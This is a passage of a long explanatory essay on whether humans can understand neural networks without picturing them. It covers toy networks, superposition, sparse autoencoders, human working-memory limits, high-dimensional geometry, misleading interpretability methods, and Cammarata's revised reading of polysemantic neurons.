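# Must people be able to picture a neural network in order to understand it?

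## What is being asked when we ask to understand a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Neural networks classify medical images, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a network's layout and the procedure that trains it, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network a little at a time until its outputs on a large collection of examples are right or nearly right. The developers can read every number in the finished program, but they usually cannot explain how it works.

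To know whether they could close that gap without an explanation that a person can follow, we need to know what it means to understand a network. It is easiest to start with a very small one.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with one input, x, and three neurons. A neuron is a single unit that takes in numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the results and passes on one number. The fixed multipliers are the weights: training sets them, and they stay the same whenever somebody uses the network. The number that a neuron passes on is its activation, and it changes with the input. Neurons A and B both read x. A multiplies it by 2 and B by −0.5, and both then apply a rule that engineers call ReLU, which turns a negative result into 0 and leaves a positive one alone. Neuron C combines the two activations and gives the output:

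A = ReLU(2x)  B = ReLU(−0.5x)  C = 0.5A + 2B

For an input of 4, A gives 8, B gives 0 (from −2), and C gives 0.5 × 8 = 4. For an input of −6, A gives 0 (from −12), B gives 3, and C gives 2 × 3 = 6. The network computes the absolute value of its input, which is the number without its sign. A handles the positive numbers and B the negative ones.

The activations of A and B are two independent numbers, and each independent number counts as one dimension. We can therefore plot this layer's activations as a point on graph paper. An input of 4 gives the point (8, 0), and an input of −6 gives (0, 3). A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction in this space. Here, one axis measures how far the input is above zero, and the other measures how far it is below zero.

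All of this fits on an index card, but current models are far larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The larger one has 1.6 trillion weights, and reading them at one per second would take about 50,000 years. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses 49 billion of its weights for each token. Each of its 61 layers takes in 7,168 numbers per token, so plotting a layer's input would require 7,168 dimensions instead of the two on a sheet of graph paper. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives an even higher count, 2.8 trillion weights, for Kimi-K3, an open model whose weights became public in July 2026.

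### Why having every number is not enough

Anyone with the hardware can print each weight of an open model and record each activation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argued that such a listing already counts as an explanation, in a sense that philosophers of science have long accepted. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. The weights, the layout, the pixel values of one image and the rule that the most probable grade wins entail the network's output, much as a law of nature and a set of starting conditions entail an event. More weights make the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction. It does become harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the person, and an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation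 as something one does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one.

The three-neuron network shows why that step is useful. Anyone who has the four weights 2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 can calculate any output, but someone who also knows that the network removes the sign can give the output for minus one million without calculating, and can see that a network with the weights 1, −1, 1 and 1 does the same job. They can also predict that without neuron B, the network would still answer correctly for every positive number but return 0 for every negative one, so a tester who tried only positive numbers would notice nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two large models can behave identically on a test while one relies on a brittle shortcut.

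A simpler explanation can also cover fewer cases. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate this with the absolute value function. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is correct and easier to understand than the full rule, but it is wrong for negative inputs.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out the computation inside a trained network from its weights and activations. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions, such as switching off a component and recording what changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as taking the network apart into components, forming hypotheses about what each component does and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. It defines success as the ability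 to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

Taking a network apart does not by itself show how it works as a whole. An accurate description of neuron A ("doubles positive numbers, ignores negative ones") doesn't reveal the absolute value, which appears only when C combines the pieces. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, raise this objection to much of the work on explaining AI. They argue that its divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this functional understanding. They propose mechanistic interpretability as a way to get it.

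### When one neuron does several jobs

In the small network each neuron has one job, but researchers have found many neurons in larger networks that are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that look unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron, in an image model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Examining neurons like these one at a time explains little about the network.

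A leading hypothesis for why one neuron responds to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose two neurons have to record three properties of a text. Korean sets them to (1, 0), a citation to (0, 1) and a web request to (1, 1), so each neuron responds to two unrelated things. The values are ambiguous only when a text is both Korean and a citation, since that also produces (1, 1). If the two seldom occur together, the network loses little by the overlap.

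Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and a neuron can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues worked out an example with a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss, which training is meant to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

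A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to undo the overlap. It turns the first network's activations into a longer list of feature strengths, in the hope that people can name each feature, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the sum of the feature strengths, so most strengths end at zero. In the example with three properties, the autoencoder could rebuild (1, 1) from "Korean" and "citation" together, with strengths that sum to 2, or from "web request" alone. The direction for "web request" runs diagonally and reaches (1, 1) at a strength of √2, about 1.41, so the penalty favours using that single feature.

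Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations and studied one that produced 4,096 features. Many of these features were far easier to label than the neurons. Opinions on the method have since diverged. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority (AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, 2025).

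To build a probe, the researcher instead starts with a property and trains a small classifier to read it from the activations. A probe for "the input is negative" in the three-neuron network would only have to check whether B is above zero. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so Barez and colleagues also ask for an intervention.

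### Finding, reading and judging

People can find an explanation, read it, or judge whether it is good. Those who discuss interpretability often don't distinguish between these roles, perhaps because one research team has usually filled all of them.

The finder decides what to measure and proposes an explanation. The reader follows the explanation and can use it, for example to predict what the network will do next. The judge decides whether the explanation is true and good enough for its purpose. This includes checking whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes and not only its outputs. Someone might say that the three-neuron network squares its input and then takes the square root. That explanation predicts every output correctly, but it is not faithful because no step in the network squares anything.

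The roles call for different abilities. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer, a network of the type that underlies today's chatbots, that learned modular addition, in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. People might do such a sum by carrying, but the model used a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. It took investigation to find this explanation, but a reader with some mathematics can follow it in an afternoon.

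A machine could make discoveries about a network and leave people to understand and check them. Suppose a sparse autoencoder searches billions of activations and isolates a direction that no researcher had thought to look for. A language model then generates the label "Korean text" from the texts that activate this direction most strongly. Both tools exist. A researcher who could never have carried out the search can read the label in a second, and can test it by trying new Korean and Japanese sentences, or by suppressing the direction and checking whether the model's Korean gets worse. Barez and colleagues similarly describe current practice as needing some automation because of the size of present models, with human judgement still essential. An interpreter agent, an AI system that runs experiments on another network and reports the results, would automate more of the search, including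 the choice of experiments.

The dispute is about whether a human needs to read an account of a neural network. A judge can sometimes score an account without understanding it, by comparing its predictions with what the network does. In those cases, it is unclear what a human reader adds.

### Two positions

A human-readable explanation is an account of a network in words, pictures or short formulas that a person can follow and use, such as "it removes the sign." An unnarrated analysis produces a prediction, a bound, an alarm or a change to a network without such an account. For example, a program can bound the output of the three-neuron network for inputs between −10 and 10 by calculating the range of each neuron in turn. A lies between 0 and 20 and B between 0 and 5, so C cannot exceed 0.5 × 20 + 2 × 5 = 20. This bound is correct but loose. The true maximum is 10, which the program misses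 because it doesn't account for A and B never being active together. Still, its bound holds for every input in the range, and the program found it without identifying the network's function as the absolute value.

One view is that an account nobody can follow is not understanding. Understanding is something a person has, so a forecast or certificate that no person can follow leaves everyone as ignorant of the network as before and adds a second opaque object. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that the patterns AI systems predict in DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand and "don't impart biological insight", however good the predictions. Someone who does follow an account can use it in ways its finder never planned, such as applying it to a new case or noticing that it answers the wrong question. They can also give their own reasons for or against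 using the network. Even an account that relies on unfamiliar machine concepts can meet this standard, because people can learn new concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and they propose new words to bridge the difference, including some for machine concepts that people would have to learn.

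But demanding a readable account limits analysis to what people can comprehend. Training rewards a network for accurate outputs, and ordinarily nothing in it favours computations that people can describe. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural human description. They observe that most research deals with concepts people readily understand, leaving the others underexplored. A researcher who insists on a readable account will study the readable part of a network and may mistake it for the whole. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, and networks already do things that people cannot, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Sharkey and colleagues take this as a clear sign that networks and people represent the world differently. Their own test of understanding, successful prediction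 and control from knowledge of the mechanism, does not require that one person be able to hold all of that knowledge in mind, though they write with human researchers in mind. If a machine can use a description with ten million terms to correctly predict where a network will fail, an engineer who discards the description as unreadable loses a way to predict those failures.

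## How far can human intuition follow a high-dimensional model?

A person can keep a few things in mind at once, while a network computes with thousands. This may suggest that nobody can ever follow what a network does, and Schwartz (2022) drew roughly that conclusion in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote the two-page comment for *Nature Reviews Physics* when many scientists hesitated to trust AI results that nobody could explain in simple terms. He called the wish for such explanations instinctive but short-sighted, and compared giving it up to accepting that we are not at the centre of the Solar System.

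Schwartz based part of his case on size. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a cat's has about 10 trillion. He compared these figures with the 540 billion weights of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model. He estimated that such models were growing tenfold every year, whereas our ancestors' brains took ten million years to triple in size. On that trend, language models would match the human brain within a few years and far exceed it by the end of the decade. He wrote that we have no more reason to expect machines to be able to explain things to us than to expect to teach calculus to a cat.

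Schwartz gives an example from physics. Top quarks are unstable, so physicists have to identify them from what they decay into. The traditional method is to look for something that theory predicts, such as signs of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data, with no theory built in, identifies top quarks significantly better. Researchers can then try to express what the network has learned as a handful of quantities that physicists recognise. Schwartz objects that the network always does better than those quantities alone. He argues that its power lies in this extra margin, which he expects to grow.

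The argument from size is weak. In *On interpretability in AI*, the AI researcher Golubeva (2022) replied within weeks that a weight is not a synapse. She mentioned work suggesting that one synapse is closer to a whole multi-layer network, and pointed out that a model's abilities also depend on its training data. The trend has not held either. Tenfold growth every year from 2022 would have produced models with about five quadrillion weights by 2026, but Kimi-K3, the largest open model mentioned above, has 2.8 trillion, about five times as many as PaLM. Models still became much more capable over those years, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how far a model has surpassed us.

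Golubeva also answered the question about the cat, writing that we can expect machines to explain themselves because we build them and can engineer them to suit our needs. That is a reason to try to build readable networks, but it doesn't make existing ones readable.

These objections don't refute the top-quark example, but the example doesn't establish Schwartz's conclusion either. He doesn't say by how much the network outperforms the handful of familiar quantities, and twenty unfamiliar ones might still explain what it does. To rule out that a person could understand the network this way, we would need to know how many quantities a person can relate to one another. Schwartz cites no experiments on this, but psychologists have run some.

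### Four variables at a time

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tried to find the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The main obstacle was that people usually group parts of a complex problem into what psychologists call chunks. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), an account of the study for general readers, gives the example of a baker who thinks of creaming the butter, sugar and egg as one step instead of three ingredients. An experiment that allows chunking measures participants' skill at chunking as well as their capacity.

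The researchers therefore chose problems that people could not easily break up. These were statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, that is a two-way interaction, which a graph can show with four bars. If icing also changes the difference between carrot and chocolate, the interaction is three-way and needs eight bars. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of bars, so a five-way interaction needs 32.

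The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students with experience of reading such data. Each problem gave them a bar graph and an incomplete sentence about it, and they had to choose the wording that made the sentence true. The researchers made sure the harder problems were not harder just because they showed more. For example, they compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, so that both displays had eight bars.

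Participants' accuracy, speed and confidence fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. They did no better than chance on five-way interactions. "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," one participant said of the four-way problems, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

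Memory researchers have arrived at a similar number. Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), collected experiments that prevented people from rehearsing or grouping items, and estimated that people can hold about four chunks on average. A rougher estimate from 1956 was seven. In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (2007), Halford, Cowan and Andrews proposed that memory and reasoning have related limits, one on the items a person can keep active and the other on the relations between them.

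Not everyone accepts that the limit is four. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) lists several studies with estimates above six. It compares a task cited as evidence for four with one cited as evidence for seven, and concludes that both draw on the same capacity. The two estimates differed by about one unit, which Morra and colleagues think people use to carry out the operation the task requires. Whether the limit is four or seven hardly matters to someone trying to picture a layer with 4,096 activations.

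In the experiments, participants had to relate unfamiliar variables all at once, in problems designed to keep them from using their usual tricks. The results are therefore weak evidence about what someone could work out on paper over a week. Halford went further in the university's announcement, saying that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and so could not understand a five-dimensional world. He may be right about what people can picture, but mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with five or even five thousand dimensions.

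### Space in 4,096 dimensions

People learn about space in three dimensions, and much of what they learn is wrong in a space with 4,096 dimensions. This affects how they interpret a network, because the angle between two features' directions determines how much the features interfere with each other. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

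Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along an axis, the second is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, where d is the number of dimensions. No axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is the second direction's number on that axis, so its typical size is 1/√d. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, and a cosine of 0.016 corresponds to an angle within one degree of a right angle.

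In three dimensions, at most three directions can all be within 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another, but in 4,096 dimensions, 20,000 directions picked at random almost certainly will be. This makes superposition far more plausible than a drawing suggests. In the earlier example, with two neurons and three properties, one direction had to run diagonally between the other two, at 45 degrees to each. A layer with thousands of neurons can represent several times as many features as it has neurons, with very little overlap between any two. The small overlaps add up when many features are active together. If 100 features with random directions are active at equal strength, their combined interference with another direction is typically about 0.16 times the strength of one feature.

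Volume behaves just as oddly. Shrinking a d-dimensional ball to 99% of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.99^d. In three dimensions this leaves 97%, so the outer 1% of the radius holds only 3% of the volume. In 1,000 dimensions, the outer 1% holds more than 99.99%. Points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball are therefore nearly all close to its surface, and the average of many such points lies near the center, where there are hardly any. People tend instead to imagine a cloud of points as densest in the middle, with only a few at the edge.

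One way to view a cloud of activations in 4,096 dimensions is to flatten it into a plot. If the cloud spreads equally in every dimension, a two-dimensional plot shows only 2/4,096 of the variance, or about 0.05%. Real activations usually spread more in some directions than in others, so a well-chosen plot can show more than that, but how much more should be measured rather than judged by eye.

Biologists record the activity of hundreds or thousands of genes in each cell, treat every cell as a point, and use programs called t-SNE and UMAP to arrange the points on a flat page. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and again in the plot. They measured the mismatch by the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all listed cells that appear on only one list. The averages were consistently above 0.7, and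 at 0.7 the two lists share only about 14 of their 30 cells.

Distances suffered too. On a flat page, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, and eight such points need seven dimensions. In data from mouse embryos, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells that were equally far apart, some close together and others widely separated. In the flat plot, the close groups and the wide groups had the same spread. By their calculation, keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. (That is the figure for the general case; a cloud that happened to lie on a flat sheet would need only two.)

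A plot can even suggest the wrong conclusion. Chari and Pachter used cells from the pancreas to compare two programs for merging data sets. In the full data, both programs had mixed the cells about equally well, but in the plots, one seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other to have kept them apart.

They also wrote a program that forces the data into any chosen shape, including an elephant, to show how little such pictures mean. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances and spread, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the comparison and got the same result, but thought the measures missed what the plots are for. They checked whether a cell's neighbours in the plot were of the same type as the cell. With t-SNE and UMAP, they were more than 90% of the time,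 compared with less than 62% for the elephant, although fewer than 40% of the exact nearest neighbours in the original data remained so in the plot. Most of the type labels had come from grouping the cells by computer, so Lause and colleagues also simulated data with known types. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, and the elephant did not.

These results are compatible because a flat plot can show fairly well which points belong together while misrepresenting how far apart the groups are. Lause and colleagues recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which the biologist should then check in the full data by other means.

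### Reasoning without a picture

The argument above that random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular takes a few lines of algebra, which apply to any number of dimensions. Readers can follow it without picturing the space, so being unable to picture something doesn't prevent people from understanding it.

People can understand interactions that exceed the four-variable limit when they are given a rule. For example, a row of switches might control a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of switches are on. The effect of each switch depends on the positions of all the others, so five switches produce a five-way interaction. Halford's participants would have seen this interaction as 32 bars and, judging by the experiment's results, would probably have had to guess. The rule is easy to understand in words, and just as easy for 4,096 switches, where the number of possible settings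 has 1,234 digits. The participants struggled because they had to read the relation off a graph in one go, which they would not need to do with a rule.

Halford's own theory allows for this. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, which builds on that theory, describes two ways around the capacity limit. One is to work in steps and carry forward only the intermediate results. The other is chunking, as when a chemist says "water" and stops thinking about two hydrogen atoms, one oxygen atom and how they are connected. Schwartz describes the same habit among physicists, who divide their models into manageable blocks, master those and then generalise. He calls good notation "of incalculable value".

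Instruments also help people follow a high-dimensional model. The software in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* marks where flattening the data into a two-dimensional plot has stretched or squeezed it, and flags places where neighbouring points have been separated or distant points pushed together. The user still sees only two dimensions, but knows which parts of the plot are unreliable. Similarly, a probe reduces thousands of a network's activations to an answer about one property.

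All of these aids have a drawback, which *Planning Following Stroke*, a study of patients that uses Halford's theory, illustrates with speed. Speed relates distance and time, but a driver reads it from a dial as a single quantity. While thinking of speed this way, the driver can't use the relation between distance and time. The dial is enough for keeping to a speed limit, but it doesn't help the driver work out how the speed would change if the same journey took longer.

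A label on a feature works like the dial. Suppose a researcher labels a direction "Korean text", but the network also uses small variations along that direction to distinguish formal Korean from informal. The researcher can use the label to predict when the feature is active, but not what later layers do with it. Chunking works when the rest of the system depends only on what the chunk keeps. In the three-neuron network, neuron C depends on A only through A's activation, so we can forget how A computed it.

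Chunking also needs a pattern. Suppose somebody sets the lamp by tossing a coin for each combination of 20 switches and writing the results in a table. The table has 1,048,576 entries, and almost certainly no rule much shorter than the table would reproduce them. Algebra would not help explain why the lamp is on, because there is nothing to understand beyond the table. This lamp is much harder to understand than the odd-number lamp, even though it has 20 switches instead of 4,096. Algebra can also prove results about typical cases, but these results may not hold for a particular network. Random directions are nearly perpendicular, but training does not pick directions at random, and two features that the network uses in similar ways may lie close together.

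Schwartz may be right about some networks. But to show that a network is beyond human understanding, one has to show that it does not divide into usable chunks, and counting its dimensions or weights does not show this. A person can also understand something important about a network without understanding all of it. Golubeva mentions a model that classified X-ray images well for one laboratory and badly for another. Researchers removed parts of its input and found that it relied largely on the laboratory's markers at the edge of the image. This explained why it failed at the second laboratory, even though the researchers could not have listed everything the model did.

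### Explanations that look right

The participants who lost track of a four-way interaction at least knew they had lost it. Halford thought another reaction was more serious. He said in the University of Queensland announcement that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves out some of the variables, and so make the wrong decision. Someone studying a network can do the same if they stop looking once they find a simple, satisfying explanation.

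In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Lindsay (2022) writes that high-dimensional systems may be hard to understand but are "easy to find stories in". Different analyses of the same recordings produce different stories about how a brain works, and the feeling of understanding is not a reliable way to choose between them. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

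Neurons that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus and little else matter far less in artificial networks than neuroscientists had assumed, according to several studies Lindsay cites, including one by Leavitt and Morcos in 2020. In some cases, networks with strongly selective neurons performed worse. For decades, neuroscientists had the intuition that such a cell was important for processing the stimulus it responded to. Early experiments encouraged this intuition because the equipment could record only one cell at a time. In artificial networks, researchers can test it by recording every neuron and switching any of them off. A neuron that responds only to cats makes a better illustration than one that responds to cats and cars, but that is no evidence that the network depends on it more.

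Pictures have misled people in a similar way. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. If the network answers "bird" and the map highlights the bird, most people will find the explanation convincing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some still looked plausible, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about birds. Those maps must reflect something else, such as the outlines in the photograph. They convince people because they highlight what people would have looked at themselves. Later studies found that slight changes to an image can alter its saliency map, and that someone can manipulate the map without changing the network's prediction.

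Labels for neurons can create the same false confidence. Suppose a neuron responds to both Korean text and web requests, and a researcher tries to identify its function by collecting the passages that activate it most. Those passages will all be Korean if they come from news articles from around the world, and all web requests if they come from computer logs. A researcher who saw only one of these sets would have no reason to doubt that the neuron represents a single concept. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported illusions of this kind in BERT, a language model from Google.

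*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects these cases and many newer ones. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under a standard analysis of the time, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the analysis didn't correct for the large number of measurements in a brain scan. If a researcher tests 400 unrelated measurements and accepts any result that has less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 20 will pass by luck alone. One standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which in this example lowers it to 0.0125%.

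The paper repeats the experiment with BERT, given random weights, in place of the fish. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some positive and some negative. Without the correction, a number of its activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentence. A simple probe also told positive from negative sentences with some accuracy. The correction would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be luck. Even random weights turn "wonderful" and "terrible" into different activations, and the probe can learn which goes with a good review, although the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

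Newer methods have the same weakness. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers have found apparently interpretable features when they applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. Methods that search for circuits, the groups of components responsible for a behaviour, have also produced explanations of random networks. Since some features of random networks are easy to label, an easy label is weak evidence that a trained network uses a feature, though these results don't show that the features of trained networks are spurious.

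The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical claim and testing it against a random network. The researcher keeps the network's layout, replaces the weights with random ones and repeats the analysis. Suppose a probe for sentiment is right 80% of the time on the trained network, where guessing would give 50%, for an apparent effect of 30 percentage points. If the same kind of probe reaches 74% on networks with random weights, training accounts for only 6 of those points. When the paper applies a test of this type to probes, some discoveries disappear and the remaining effects shrink substantially.

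A researcher can compare a trained network with one whose weights are all random, with a copy in which only one block is randomised, or with a copy from partway through training. The choice depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a feature appeared late in training, for example, one would compare the finished network with an earlier version, since comparing it with a random network would only show that the feature appeared at some point.

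The paper calls this a low bar, because an explanation can beat every random network and still be wrong. Several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. Looking inside the three-neuron network was enough to rule out squares and square roots, but larger networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If a researcher switches one off, another may take over, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. The paper therefore recommends that researchers use more targeted interventions and state which questions their explanation should answer and how uncertain they are about it.

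These experiments count against relying on intuition to judge explanations of a network. People accepted saliency maps and neuron labels that told them little about the network, and they could not see the problem by looking at them. Researchers exposed the errors by comparing what the same method produced with and without a trained network, rather than by asking whether anyone found the explanation convincing.

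The same experiments cannot show whether intuition is any good at finding explanations, because they start from an explanation that a person or program has already proposed. The flat plots of cells are encouraging, since a biologist who guesses from such a plot that two neighbouring cells are of the same type will usually be right. Lindsay is more worried about what researchers never think to look for. She argues that if they develop their methods on tidy examples, those methods may find only the simple mechanisms they already expect, when most of the procedures a network could carry out are unexplored. She also notes that analyses which lead nowhere tend to go unpublished. To find out how good human hunches about networks are, researchers would have to record the failed ones too.

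## Do networks use concepts that people can share?

A person cannot follow thousands of numbers but might follow an account that replaces each large group of them with one familiar idea. That works only if the network uses such ideas. For years, a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, was well-known evidence that networks often don't. This neuron, mentioned earlier, responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call it 4e:55, after its layer and its number in that layer.

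### A neuron that the experts misread

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues presented 4e:55 as a polysemantic neuron in *Zoom In*, a 2020 article about InceptionV1. They rejected the idea that the neuron detects some feature shared by cats and cars. When they generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that linked them.

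In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that he and his colleagues misread this neuron and much of their other early evidence. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's newsletter post about the essay, quotes Cammarata's account of how he changed his mind. He opened a grid of images that he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, and saw a V. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both make that shape.

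HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that other pointed things also excite the neuron, including a pool table's corner and the front of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

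The previous section gave reasons to distrust an interpretation that arrives in a few seconds and feels obvious. Given enough pictures, people can find a common element in almost anything. The V interpretation has better support than that, because it covers cases that "cats or cars" does not. Nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a cat-and-car neuron would have expected it to fire for a pool table. But the revision leaves some doubt about how much of the neuron's response the V explains. If the neuron detects cats and cars as well as a shape, a V drawn on paper may excite it less than a cat does. A stricter test would be to choose new images in advance, including round-faced cats and cars seen head-on, and predict the neuron's response to each.

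Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He says that, to his knowledge, nobody had noticed them before. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it to someone without using groups of nouns. Researchers who sort images by the objects in them will tend to miss a concept such as "pointed, facing left", even though a child could learn it.

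### Branching or packing

If Cammarata is right, superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixtures of features in InceptionV1's neurons. If a network overlapped unrelated features only to save neurons, many groupings would work about equally well, so a researcher who knew one of a neuron's features could infer almost nothing about the others.

He calls his alternative recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then comes to detect related patterns during training, and each of these can lead to more. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might take this for an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that rewrites data as letters and digits. When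 he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is the right explanation, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated things into each one. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had a separate neuron for each kind.

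He also tested whether the network's design made its neurons hard to interpret. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this result holds up, whether people can share a network's concepts depends partly on its design, and developers could choose designs that make sharing easier.

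His third argument concerns the circuit that first gave researchers the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. When he re-examined the circuit, he found no later neuron that recovers it. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

This is substantial evidence about one family of image networks, though Cammarata did the judging himself and calls the essay a working hypothesis. It does not rule out superposition. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built toy networks with more features than neurons, and these networks learned to overlap their features.

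Even without superposition, neurons would not necessarily be the right units to study. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can come to respond to several features. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons can take negative values, and the activations (1, 1) stand for Korean text and (1, −1) for a citation. There are as many neurons as features, and the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. A researcher would have to look along the diagonals to separate them.

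*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with the network's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The components accounted for more of what the network did, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could blame its design, but the result shows that neurons are not always the easiest parts of a network to interpret.

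### What the percentages count

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. The ReLU neurons in the three-neuron network could not go below zero, but most current language models use neurons that compute two numbers from their input and multiply them. One number acts as a gate, which lets almost nothing through when its own input is well below zero. When the gate is open, the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can push the model's computation in either of two opposite directions.

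Counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons. If one pole of a neuron responds to Korean and the other to web requests, the audit records two clean poles, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated things. If clean poles were distributed at random, having 90% of poles clean would mean that only 81% of neurons were clean at both poles.

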